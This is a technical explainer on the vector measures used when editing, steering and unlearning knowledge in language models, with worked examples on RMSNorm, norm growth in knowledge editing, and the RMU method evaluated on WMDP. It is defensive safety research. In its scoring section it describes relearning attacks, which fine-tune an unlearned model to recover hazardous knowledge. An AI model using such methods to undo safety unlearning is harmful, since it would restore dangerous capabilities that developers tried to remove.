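# Cosine, dot-product and distance objectives for editing and unlearning in neural activations

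## Activations, similarity measures and the two ways of editing

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises at every layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. Some methods change a model's knowledge or behavior by acting on these activations. Some of them are used for *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible, from a trained model. Others push a model toward expressing a certain sentiment or refusing a request while it is running.

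Every such editing or unlearning method needs a measure of how far an activation has moved or should move. The usual measures are the angle between two vectors, their dot product, the distance between them, and their lengths. The choice matters because training produces whatever change improves the measure used, which may not be the change the researcher intended.

### Activations, the residual stream and MLP outputs

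Let h be the current value of an activation and h0 its value in the unedited model. Both are vectors, with a few hundred entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back. The running total is the *residual stream*, and after n blocks it equals

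h = embedding + (attention output 1 + MLP output 1) + … + (attention output n + MLP output n),

where the embedding is the vector that the model looks up for the token at the start. Adding a vector to the stream therefore deletes nothing. Whatever an earlier layer contributed stays in the sum until some later layer adds its negative.

The MLP outputs have a simple form of their own. Leaving out bias terms, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write the output for an incoming vector h as

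MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h).

Each neuron i has two fixed vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ. The layer takes the dot product of h with kᵢ and passes it through a nonlinear function σ, which gives the neuron's strength aᵢ. It then multiplies vᵢ by aᵢ and adds the result to the output. Many recent models insert a further gating step. The dot product is therefore part of the network's computation as well as a measure researchers use.

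An editing method can act on the residual stream, which holds contributions from every layer so far, or on a single MLP output before it joins the stream. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) act on the MLP output, reasoning that a model stores its factual knowledge mainly in the MLP layers.

### Why a direction can stand for a concept

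A single entry of an activation need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that the whole residual stream could be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, so the individual axes are not special. Researchers look for meaning in directions instead. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, states the *linear representation hypothesis* as the claim that language models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space.

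Finding a candidate direction for a concept takes little work. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) took 256 pairs of completions, with one of each pair showing the concept and the other its opposite. They averaged the activations on each side, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction f. The dot product h · f then gives the amount of the concept in an activation h, and what remains of h after subtracting (h · f)f is at right angles to f. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a causal definition, in which a direction represents an attribute if adding some of it to the model's representation raises the probability of that attribute.

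Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether an activation encodes a concept in its direction or its length. They trained linear classifiers to detect the concept from the full activation, from the activation divided by its length, or from the length alone. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, the classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length stayed near chance. This is decent evidence for paying attention to angles, but it concerns broad attributes of text, whereas unlearning usually targets single facts. Changing an activation's length can also matter, since in the same study length affected how fluent the model's text remained.

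*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect models to represent concepts as directions. It proves, for a simplified mathematical model of text, that next-token training and gradient descent together push concepts toward a linear form. Researchers disagree about how far this extends to real models. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, accepts the weak hypothesis that some features are approximately linear, but calls the strong hypothesis that nearly all are "almost certainly false" for transformers. Some features seem to lie along curves or curved surfaces. Cosine similarity may still be informative for these features. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that it can reflect the shortest path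 between two points along the curve or surface.

### Norm, dot product, cosine similarity and distance

The *norm* of a vector, |h|, is its ordinary length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *dot product* h · h0 multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. *Cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by both norms,

cos(h, h0) = (h · h0) / (|h| |h0|),

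and runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). *Euclidean distance* is the norm of the difference, |h − h0|.

The vectors h0 = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3) both have norm 5. Their dot product is 4·3 + 3·4 = 24, their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, and their difference h − h0 = (1, −1) has length √2. Doubling h while keeping h0 fixed doubles the dot product to 48 and increases the distance to √29, but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.96.

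| Measure | h = (4, 3) | h doubled to (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of h | 5 | 10 |
| Dot product with h0 | 24 | 48 |
| Cosine similarity with h0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Distance from h0 | 1.41 | 5.39 |

Of the four values, only cosine similarity stays the same. A training objective that contains only cosines would therefore have the same value for both columns, even if the next layer behaved quite differently on them. The norm does not measure direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so a limit on length alone does not distinguish them.

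Distance combines the other quantities, since

|h − h0|² = |h|² + |h0|² − 2(h · h0).

In the example this gives 25 + 25 − 48 = 2 before the doubling and 100 + 25 − 96 = 29 after it. A large distance can come from a turn, a change of length, or both, and the distance alone is not enough to tell which. The dot product is similarly ambiguous. It equals |h| |h0| times the cosine, so it falls when h turns away from h0 and also when h shrinks without turning. For vectors of nonzero length, the dot product and cosine similarity are both zero exactly when the vectors are at right angles.

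Rotating the coordinates leaves all four measures unchanged, but stretching them along one axis can change all four. This matters because, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* describes, applying an invertible matrix to the context vectors and a compensating matrix to the vectors for candidate next tokens can change angles and lengths while leaving every prediction the same. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* describes it as surprising that Euclidean geometry matches meaning as often as it does, because the standard training objective does not single out that geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Most editing methods still use plain Euclidean measures, and experiments are needed to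 determine whether these are good enough.

### Editing by fine-tuning and editing by steering

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored parameters from which it computes every activation. For unlearning, researchers prepare two bodies of text. The *forget set* carries the knowledge to remove, and the *retain set* covers what the model should keep. Training then minimises a sum of two terms,

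L = L_forget + λ · L_retain,

where the *forget loss* drives the removal, the *retain loss* penalises change on the retain set, and the weight λ settles the trade between them.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They keep a frozen copy of the original model. At each step they run the model on a batch of forget text and a batch of retain text and record the activations at one chosen layer. They then compute both losses, with the frozen copy as reference, and adjust the weights to lower the total. They found it sufficient to update the chosen layer and the two before it.

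Both terms need a measure of similarity or distance. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the same two-term objective with squared distances and with cosine similarities, which shows how easily one can replace the other in the formula. Among the established methods, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pulls forget-set activations toward a fixed random vector by squared distance, and Circuit Breakers lowers the cosine similarity between h and h0 on harmful text. The weight λ also matters. Atil and colleagues let a learning algorithm choose it during training, and in their experiments on toxic language it ended at 78 for Mistral-7B and at 0.41 for Olmo3-7B.

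*Steering* leaves the weights alone and alters activations while the model runs. The basic operation, as *VIAS* (2026) sets it out, is

h ← h + αv,

with v a fixed direction for some concept and α a strength that the operator picks. The addition happens at a chosen layer, at every step of text generation.

A person who steers a model knows exactly which vector they added to the residual stream and can compute the resulting angle and length. Fine-tuning specifies only a loss, which gradient descent lowers by changing the weights. If the measure fails to capture something important about the activations, the person steering can at least see what it misses, whereas gradient descent may lower the loss by exploiting the omission. However, anyone who runs the model can leave out the steering step, so steering offers little protection once the weights are public.

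### Scoring an edit

One of the few tests used throughout this literature is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built from four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and topics close to it, so that publishing them does little harm. Guessing yields 25%, and successful unlearning lowers a model's accuracy to about that level. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity before unlearning, roughly 39 and 33 points above guessing.

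Accuracies from different papers are not exactly comparable, because researchers filter the questions. For instance, Sondej and Yang dropped questions with long answers and those on which their model did worse than chance, and kept 144 in biology and 203 in cybersecurity.

The other half of the score is *disruption*, the loss of performance on anything that was supposed to stay the same. A common measure is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge on which Llama-3.1-8B scores 65.1%. The average can hide large drops in individual subjects. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points (58.5% to 57.0%), but scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, dropped sharply.

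The second gauge is WikiText loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions on Wikipedia articles. Steering papers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of this loss. The loss changes with every small shift in the predicted probabilities, while a multiple-choice answer changes only when one option overtakes another, so the loss should reveal slight damage sooner. It is less reliable when WikiText also serves as the retain set, as it did for Li and colleagues and still does in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). A model trained to stay unchanged on those articles will show less damage on them than on other text.

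An unlearning method may remove more knowledge only because it damages the model more, so a fair comparison holds disruption fixed. Sondej and Yang set a *disruption budget*, stopping a run of their own method as soon as WikiText loss has risen by more than 0.1%. Within that limit, the methods they compared against lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one percentage point, so those methods received a budget of 3%. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, allowed a fall of up to 5% in accuracy on retained questions. Sondej and Yang describe this as 5% of the retain loss, but accuracy and loss are different scales, so the 5% budget is not exactly fifty times the 0.1% budget.

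Deeb and Roger's paper also introduces the *relearning test*, which is used to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from the weights or only made it hard to access. They start with facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone and test it on V. Since T contains almost no information about V, any recovered accuracy on V must come from knowledge that was still in the weights after unlearning. In their experiments, T has 628 items and V has 157.

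Researchers summarise the outcome in slightly different ways. Deeb and Roger divide the accuracy on V by what the original model reaches after the same fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues report how much the fine-tuning raises accuracy. Sondej and Yang fine-tune for 100 passes over the data and take the peak of the smoothed accuracy curve, which favours the attacker.

High accuracy on V is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but low accuracy shows only that this fine-tuning failed to recover it. Guessable questions also make the result harder to interpret. Among the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning raised accuracy, Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest.

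All these tests come after the edit, but the measure in the loss shapes the edit itself, and it can indicate success even when the edit has removed little. For example, adding the perpendicular vector (−8, 6) to h0 = (3, 4) gives h = (−5, 10). Cosine similarity with h0 drops from 1 to 0.45, but the dot product with h0 is still 25, and the sum still contains all of h0. It therefore matters which changes to an activation improve each measure and which leave it unchanged.

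## How the length of an activation affects later layers

Adding (−8, 6) to h0 = (3, 4) lengthened the activation from 5 to 11.2 and left all of h0 in the sum. Later layers may still respond to h0 quite differently, because a language model rescales what each layer reads from the residual stream, while the stream itself keeps its full length.

### What a layer reads and what it writes

Most current models are *pre-norm* transformers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the two steps of a block as

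h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h)),
h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid)).

The input to each layer passes through Norm. The vector at the front of each sum does not.

In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, as Vu and Nguyen (2025) note in *Angular Steering*, Norm is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. For an activation with d entries it works as follows:

1. Square the entries, average them and take the square root. The result, RMS(h), equals |h|/√d.
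2. Divide every entry by RMS(h). The vector now has length √d, whatever its length was before.
3. Multiply each entry by its own learned gain, which is the same for every input.

For h = (3, 4), RMS(h) is 5/√2 ≈ 3.54, and dividing h by it gives (0.85, 1.13). For h = (6, 8), RMS(h) is 7.07, and the division gives (0.85, 1.13) again. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) derives this invariance to scale in general. The normalized vectors lie on a sphere, which the gains then stretch into an ellipsoid. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that every output lies on this ellipsoid.

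Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average entry from each entry and then divides by the standard deviation. It turns (1, 2, 6) into (−2, −1, 3) and then into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), before applying gains and a learned offset. Doubling the input doesn't change the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm, but adding 10 to every entry changes the output of RMSNorm only.

The length of an activation does not affect the input to a single layer, because RMSNorm removes it. Vu and Nguyen take RMSNorm as a sign that direction carries the representation, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) calls residual magnitude "close to free in the forward direction". But length still affects later layers through the residual stream. If the activation h doubles, the next layer computes the same output m as before, but the stream is then 2h + m instead of h + m. This generally points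 in a different direction, so the layer after that gets a different input.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and a later layer adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it. The stream turns by 11.3°, and after it is scaled to length 1, the added vector contributes a component of 0.196. If an earlier edit had inflated the stream to length 50, the same addition would turn it by only 2.3° and contribute a component of 0.040, about a fifth as much. To have its original effect, the layer would need to add a vector of length 10, but nothing in its weights makes it do so. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in unedited models, where a layer can match the size of the stream only on average, so it writes too little on tokens with unusually long streams and too much on tokens with short ones.

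Information already in the stream shrinks in the same way. Scaling h = (−5, 10) to length 1 leaves a component of 0.45 along h0, where the original activation had 1. Ignoring the gains, a neuron that responds to h0 now gets less than half the signal from it. That 0.45 is also the cosine similarity between h and h0, so for edits to the residual stream, cosine similarity tracks the next layer's input more closely than the dot product does. But in most models, MLP outputs are added to the stream without normalisation, so doubling an MLP output doubles its contribution.

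Length also affects training. Since Norm gives the same output for h and 10h, a small change to 10h has only a tenth of the effect of the same change to h, and the gradient passed back through Norm is a tenth as large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes residual magnitude as important in the backward pass. An edit that lengthens forget-set activations might therefore slow relearning without erasing the knowledge, though an optimiser that rescales its gradients would undo some of this.

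### How the stream grows from layer to layer

Unedited models already have streams that lengthen with depth. If a layer adds m to h, then

|h + m|² = |h|² + |m|² + 2(h · m),

so the stream gets longer unless m points against h strongly enough for the last term to outweigh |m|². *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the case of independent layer outputs of length 1, where the expected squared length after L layers is L and the length is therefore about √L. If the outputs line up with the stream instead, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* describes for early training, growth is roughly linear.

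*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) summarises measurements on several trained models in which the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over the layers. The matrices that write to the stream grow at a similar rate, while those that read from it stay about the same size. Later layers therefore partly make up for the longer stream by writing longer vectors.

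In Llama 3.1 70B, later layers do not fully compensate for the growing length of the stream. Csordás and colleagues ran ten maths problems through the model and divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream. The ratio held steady over the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. They point to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, as discouraging later layers from compensating. Layers with a small ratio can still matter to the model's prediction. Skipping layers in the second half changed the computations of later layers little, but it affected the prediction as much as skipping earlier layers did.

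They also found that many layers in the first half of the network write vectors pointing partly against the residual stream, which they interpret as erasing information. Erasing is especially sensitive to length because a layer that writes −2 along some direction cancels a component of 2, but leaves 8 if an edit has increased that component to 10.

Some recent designs no longer use a plain sum of layer outputs. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the developers of the Kimi models call each layer's shrinking share of the sum "dilution" and replaced the sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks and selects from at most nine sources each time. The example with lengths 10 and 50 does not apply directly to such a model. *LayerRoPE*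 (2026) lists several fixes that keep the sum, including one that multiplies each block's normalised input by a factor that decreases with depth. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in many unlearning experiments, uses the plain sum.

### How much length varies in an unedited model

How far an edit pushes an activation's norm outside its usual range depends on how much the norm normally varies. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation on text from ten sources, including news, code and scientific papers. They report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norm divided by its average. The table gives their values three quarters of the way through each model.

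| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

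At the last prompt token, norms are tightly concentrated in the Llama and Qwen models and widely spread in Gemma. Doubling an average activation puts its norm 12.5 standard deviations above the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 1.9 in Gemma. The jump in norm that RMU causes on forget text could therefore be far outside the normal range of one model and less unusual in another. Gemma's spread also varies widely with the text, from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

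Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma differs because it normalises after its layers. Vu and Nguyen note that Gemma 2 normalises both before and after the attention and MLP layers, so it also rescales those layers' outputs. Neither paper tests whether this normalisation causes the spread.

The large values in the middle column come mostly from the first token. In Llama and Qwen models, this token acts as an *attention sink*, a position that attracts a lot of attention from later tokens whatever its content, and its activation can have a far larger norm than those of other tokens. A squared distance averaged over all prompt tokens could therefore mostly reflect the first token unless the researcher excludes it. A limit on length should also be relative to each token's original norm, since giving every activation the same target length makes little sense.

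### What the probes leave open

On film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva's classifiers, or *probes*, were 92.5% accurate when given the full activation, 92.4% when given only its direction and 53.4% when given only its norm. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling activations to length 1, which keeps only their direction, never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, where guessing gives about 50%.

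The evidence is weaker for truthfulness in Gemma, where the probe on the full activation reached only 57.6%, so there was little information to find in either direction or length. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap on the same dataset was 70.1% to 57.9%. A linear probe on a single number can also do little more than set a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made activations unusually short in some texts and unusually long in others.

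Even a perfect probe result would not show that changing the length is harmless, because the probes test only whether natural differences in length reveal a concept. In most of these models, those differences are under 10% at the last prompt token, so they provide very little evidence about what happens when an edit doubles the length. A probe also reads only the activation itself, while later layers add more vectors to it. Sentiment could remain perfectly readable from the direction even if every later layer's addition had shrunk to a fifth of its usual size relative to the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva's own steering experiments show that changing only the length can make text much less fluent.

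There is also direct evidence that models use length. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the final layer that writes a large vector but has almost no direct effect on the scores of possible next tokens. Activating it lengthens the stream, so the last LayerNorm shrinks everything else. The tokens stay in roughly the same order, but their probabilities move closer together. If the only two candidates have scores of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 88%, and halving both scores lowers this to 73%. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that such neurons write almost entirely to directions that the final scoring matrix maps close to zero.

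*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this explanation by comparing ordinary GPT-2 models with versions fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Disabling the three strongest of these neurons changed the loss of the ordinary models but had almost no effect on the versions without LayerNorm, which is good evidence that the neurons work by changing the activation's length. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports a related effect in a model with RMSNorm. Removing certain directions that the scoring matrix maps almost to zero changed the spread of the predicted probabilities much more than removing random directions did.

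An edit that lengthens the residual stream near the output could unintentionally make the model less confident. This would raise WikiText loss but might barely change MMLU accuracy.

### Norm growth when researchers edit many facts

*Knowledge editing*, which changes single facts in a model's weights, is a fairly clear example of what happens when nothing limits length. A common family of methods works in two steps. To make a model answer "Singapore" when asked for the capital of Malaysia, these methods first use gradient descent to find an MLP output v that produces the new answer. They then use a formula to change the last matrix W of that MLP so that W maps its input for "Malaysia" to v and maps inputs from unrelated text to nearly the same outputs as before. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that one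 of these methods, MEMIT, minimises squared distances for both parts of the second step. Neither part directly limits the norm of W.

In one study, 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100, raised the norm of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to twice its original value with AlphaEdit, a newer method. The norm never fell from one edit to the next. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a larger increase in GPT-J, where 10,000 edits raised the norm of one matrix from 105.5 to 20,946.7, about 200 times its original value.

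Matrices with larger norms write longer vectors, which come to dominate the residual stream. Gupta and colleagues added up the lengths of all attention and MLP outputs on Wikipedia text and computed each layer's share. Layer 8's MLP accounted for 1% of the total before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", meaning that the edited layers succeed partly by outweighing the rest of the model, including the layers that unrelated tasks depend on.

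To test whether this growth causes the damage, they added a penalty on |W − W0|², where W0 is the original matrix. On Llama-3-8B, a combined score for making the edits and leaving neighbouring facts unchanged rose from 50.1 to 71.9, and the model kept its performance on other tasks for longer. Stopping the search for v earlier, which addresses overfitting, raised the score only to 57.2. But the penalty discourages every change to the matrix, including changes that do not lengthen it, so the test does not isolate the effect of length. The penalty also helped much less with AlphaEdit.

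Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, come closer to isolating it. For the simplest version of the update, with k as the MLP's internal input for the edited fact, they derive

|W_new|² = |W_old|² + (|v_new|² − |v_old|²) / |k|².

The matrix grows whenever the new output, v, is longer than the old one. The study also found that larger matrices lead to longer new outputs at the next edit, so the matrix's norm grows roughly exponentially. Its fix rescales each v to a typical length from the unedited model without changing its direction. Averaged over the settings tested, edit success rose from 51.9% to 89.3%, and models took more than four times as many edits before breaking down. After 500 edits, activations on unrelated factual prompts also stayed much closer to where they started. Because the rescaling changes only the length of each v, this is stronger evidence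 that excess length does harm. However, a less damaged model will also produce different directions at later edits, so length may not explain all of the improvement.

The weights can grow without making the whole stream longer. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) edited layer 17 of GPT2-XL 2,000 times. The edited matrix grew, but the stream at layer 40 shrank to almost half its original length. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing* found the same combination, with longer outputs from the edited layers and shorter ones from the layers after them. Measuring only the length of the final stream would miss the longer outputs from the edited layers.

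The GPT2-XL study also found that matrix norms grow during ordinary fine-tuning and continued pretraining of Llama-2-7B. It suggests that this does no harm because all the matrices grow together. The normalisation argument supports this explanation, since each layer would receive the same normalised input as before if the embedding and every layer's output grew by the same factor. Editing a few layers makes the growth uneven. It also changed the directions of activations in GPT2-XL, where simple classifiers that had distinguished the original model's layers almost perfectly began to assign the edited model's activations to the wrong layers. Length may therefore not account for all of the damage.

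## Squared distance to a random target

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) deliberately lengthens activations, which grew as an unwanted side effect in the knowledge-editing experiments. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 alongside the WMDP test, and researchers still use it as a baseline for methods such as MLP Breaking, which lowers a dot product instead.

The first release of the WMDP paper contained a more elaborate method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make the model resemble a novice. When Li and colleagues tested its parts separately, they found that its effect came from making activations longer, not from the direction. Replacing the novice direction with a random one of the same target length gave the same performance. They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such long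 activations.

The forget loss of RMU is

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of |h − cu|²,

where h is the activation at one chosen layer, u is a random vector of length 1 and c is a number that sets the target length. The loss reaches zero when h equals cu for every token of the forget text. The original activation h0 does not appear in it, so the target is the same whatever the text is about.

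### One training step

Before training, RMU draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of u, scales the vector to length 1 and keeps it fixed. At each training step, it computes the forget loss by subtracting cu from each h, squaring the length of the difference and averaging over tokens. It then adds α times the retain loss, which is also a squared distance, and adjusts only MLP weights to lower the total.

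To remove two topics, Li and colleagues alternate between them, with one update on biology and the next on cybersecurity.

Suppose h = (3, 4), u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 20, so the target cu is (16, 12). The squared distance is 13² + 8² = 233. The gradient with respect to h is 2(h − cu), so a step against it moves h straight toward the target. Moving a tenth of the way gives (4.3, 4.8), which lengthens the activation from 5 to 6.4 and lowers the loss to 189. Real training changes weights that all tokens share, so it can't move a single activation like this, and each activation follows its own gradient only roughly.

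Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and to 300 for Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B. They trained at layer 7 in Zephyr and Mixtral and at layer 15 in Yi. In Yi, activation norms on the forget text rose sharply after about 200 steps, while norms on harmless text from related subjects stayed near their original values.

In the revised paper, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in Zephyr, from 75.3% to 30.7% in Yi and from 74.8% to 34.0% in Mixtral. MMLU accuracy fell by only one or two points in each model. Zephyr's accuracy on the chemistry questions, which were not a target of the unlearning, stayed at 45.8%, so RMU can separate chemistry from biology. But Zephyr's accuracy on MMLU's textbook virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, so RMU did not separate that material from dangerous virology.

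### Length and direction in one loss

Because u has length 1, expanding the squared distance gives

|h − cu|² = |h|² + c² − 2c|h| cos(h, u).

Subtracting 2c|h| and adding it back turns this into

|h − cu|² = (|h| − c)² + 2c|h| (1 − cos(h, u)).

The first term is zero only when the activation has length c, and the second, for a nonzero activation, only when it points exactly along u. In the example, the first term is (5 − 20)² = 225 and the second is 2 · 20 · 5 · 0.04 = 8, for a total of 233. Almost all of the loss comes from the difference in length, because the activation already points nearly along u.

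The two terms are not independent, since |h| also multiplies the second. For a fixed direction with a positive cosine, the length that minimises the loss is c · cos(h, u), which is shorter than c unless h points exactly along u. If h is at a right angle to u, making it longer raises the loss. The loss therefore rewards only length along u, up to c.

This is consistent with the finding that the choice of direction in CUT did not matter. One random direction may work as well as another for lowering WMDP accuracy, but the loss still needs some fixed direction for the activations to grow along.

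The average over tokens adds another effect. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) splits the loss into a term that moves the mean activation to cu and a term that collapses all the activations onto each other. Writing h̄ for the mean over forget-set tokens, the split is

average of |h − cu|² = |h̄ − cu|² + average of |h − h̄|².

The second part contains neither c nor u, so it shrinks whenever the forget-set activations become more alike, wherever they end up. If the whole loss reached zero, the word for a virus and the word for a piece of malware would have the same activation at that layer, and later layers could not use that activation to distinguish them.

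*Forget What Comes Next* also proves that RMU's loss is an upper bound on the forget objective of PINT, the paper's own method, which aims for statistical independence without a fixed target. Lowering RMU's loss far enough therefore achieves this independence, but it also forces every activation to one particular point.

### How random the target is

The range of the random numbers has a consequence that is easy to miss. Every entry of u is positive, so any two such vectors point in broadly similar directions. The product of two independent numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 averages 1/4, and the square of one such number averages 1/3. For long vectors, the cosine between two draws is therefore close to

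(1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75,

an angle of about 41°. With 4,096 entries, nearly all pairs fall within 0.02 of this value. Two directions chosen evenly from all possible ones would have a cosine near 0.

These targets all lie about 30° from the vector whose entries are all equal. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry, which would remove this shared component and halve the target's length. RMSNorm keeps the component, and all three models that Li and colleagues unlearned use RMSNorm.

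*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a student thesis on Gemma-2-2B, estimates the direction in which RMU shifts activations on biology prompts and, separately, on cybersecurity prompts. The two directions had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, which duahaulaplanh interprets as a single mechanism shared by both topics. But two independently drawn targets would already have a cosine of about 0.75, so most of the similarity could come from how the targets are sampled.

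Later papers sometimes describe a different vector. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes the target as drawn from a normal distribution, so its entries are negative as often as positive. The paper argues that a random vector mixes parts related to the forget topic with unrelated parts, so some of each update does not push activations away from the topic. Its method instead picks a target within directions judged irrelevant to the topic. How much this mixing matters depends on how many directions the topic occupies. If it occupies 40 out of 4,096, a vector with a uniformly random direction has on average about 1% of its squared length in those 40.

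There is better evidence that the direction matters for behaviour outside the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness. In both Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, this raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and RMU still removed the WMDP knowledge. So a direction can change how the model behaves elsewhere even if it makes no difference to WMDP accuracy. This may also be true of the all-positive vectors in ordinary RMU.

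### What the later layers receive

In 2024, researchers ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and through the original, and compared activations at the last token. The two models' activations were similar before the trained layer. The effect of the loss appeared at that layer, where the cosine similarity between the activations dropped sharply and the norm in the RMU model jumped. The researchers concluded that RMU mostly makes the model add a large "junk" vector to the residual stream on hazardous text, and changes little on other text. The model then answers hazardous questions with stray words and blank lines.

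If the junk vector is five times as long as h0 and at a right angle to it, the next layer still receives the original information after normalisation, but at about a fifth of its usual strength. It also receives a much larger signal that is the same for every hazardous question.

It is less clear how the MLP weights produce the junk. The output vectors of neurons that respond to hazardous text may turn toward u during training, which would also destroy what those neurons used to contribute. A preliminary test of this idea was inconclusive.

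Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, worked out what such activations do to the model's output. They assume that unlearning succeeds, so that h = cu + ε for every forget-set token, with ε a small random error. Writing g for all the later layers and W for the final scoring matrix, the scores of possible next tokens are

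W g(cu + ε) ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε,

where J holds the rates at which the output of g changes with its input. The first part is the same for every hazardous prompt. The second is random noise. Dang and colleagues therefore expected the scores to look random and the model to become less confident.

To test this, they asked Zephyr-7B 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions before and after RMU, let it generate 30 tokens per question, and recorded the highest score for each token. After RMU, the scores clustered around a lower value, as predicted, and spread less widely. The narrower spread fits the first part of the formula, since the same input to the later layers should produce similar scores.

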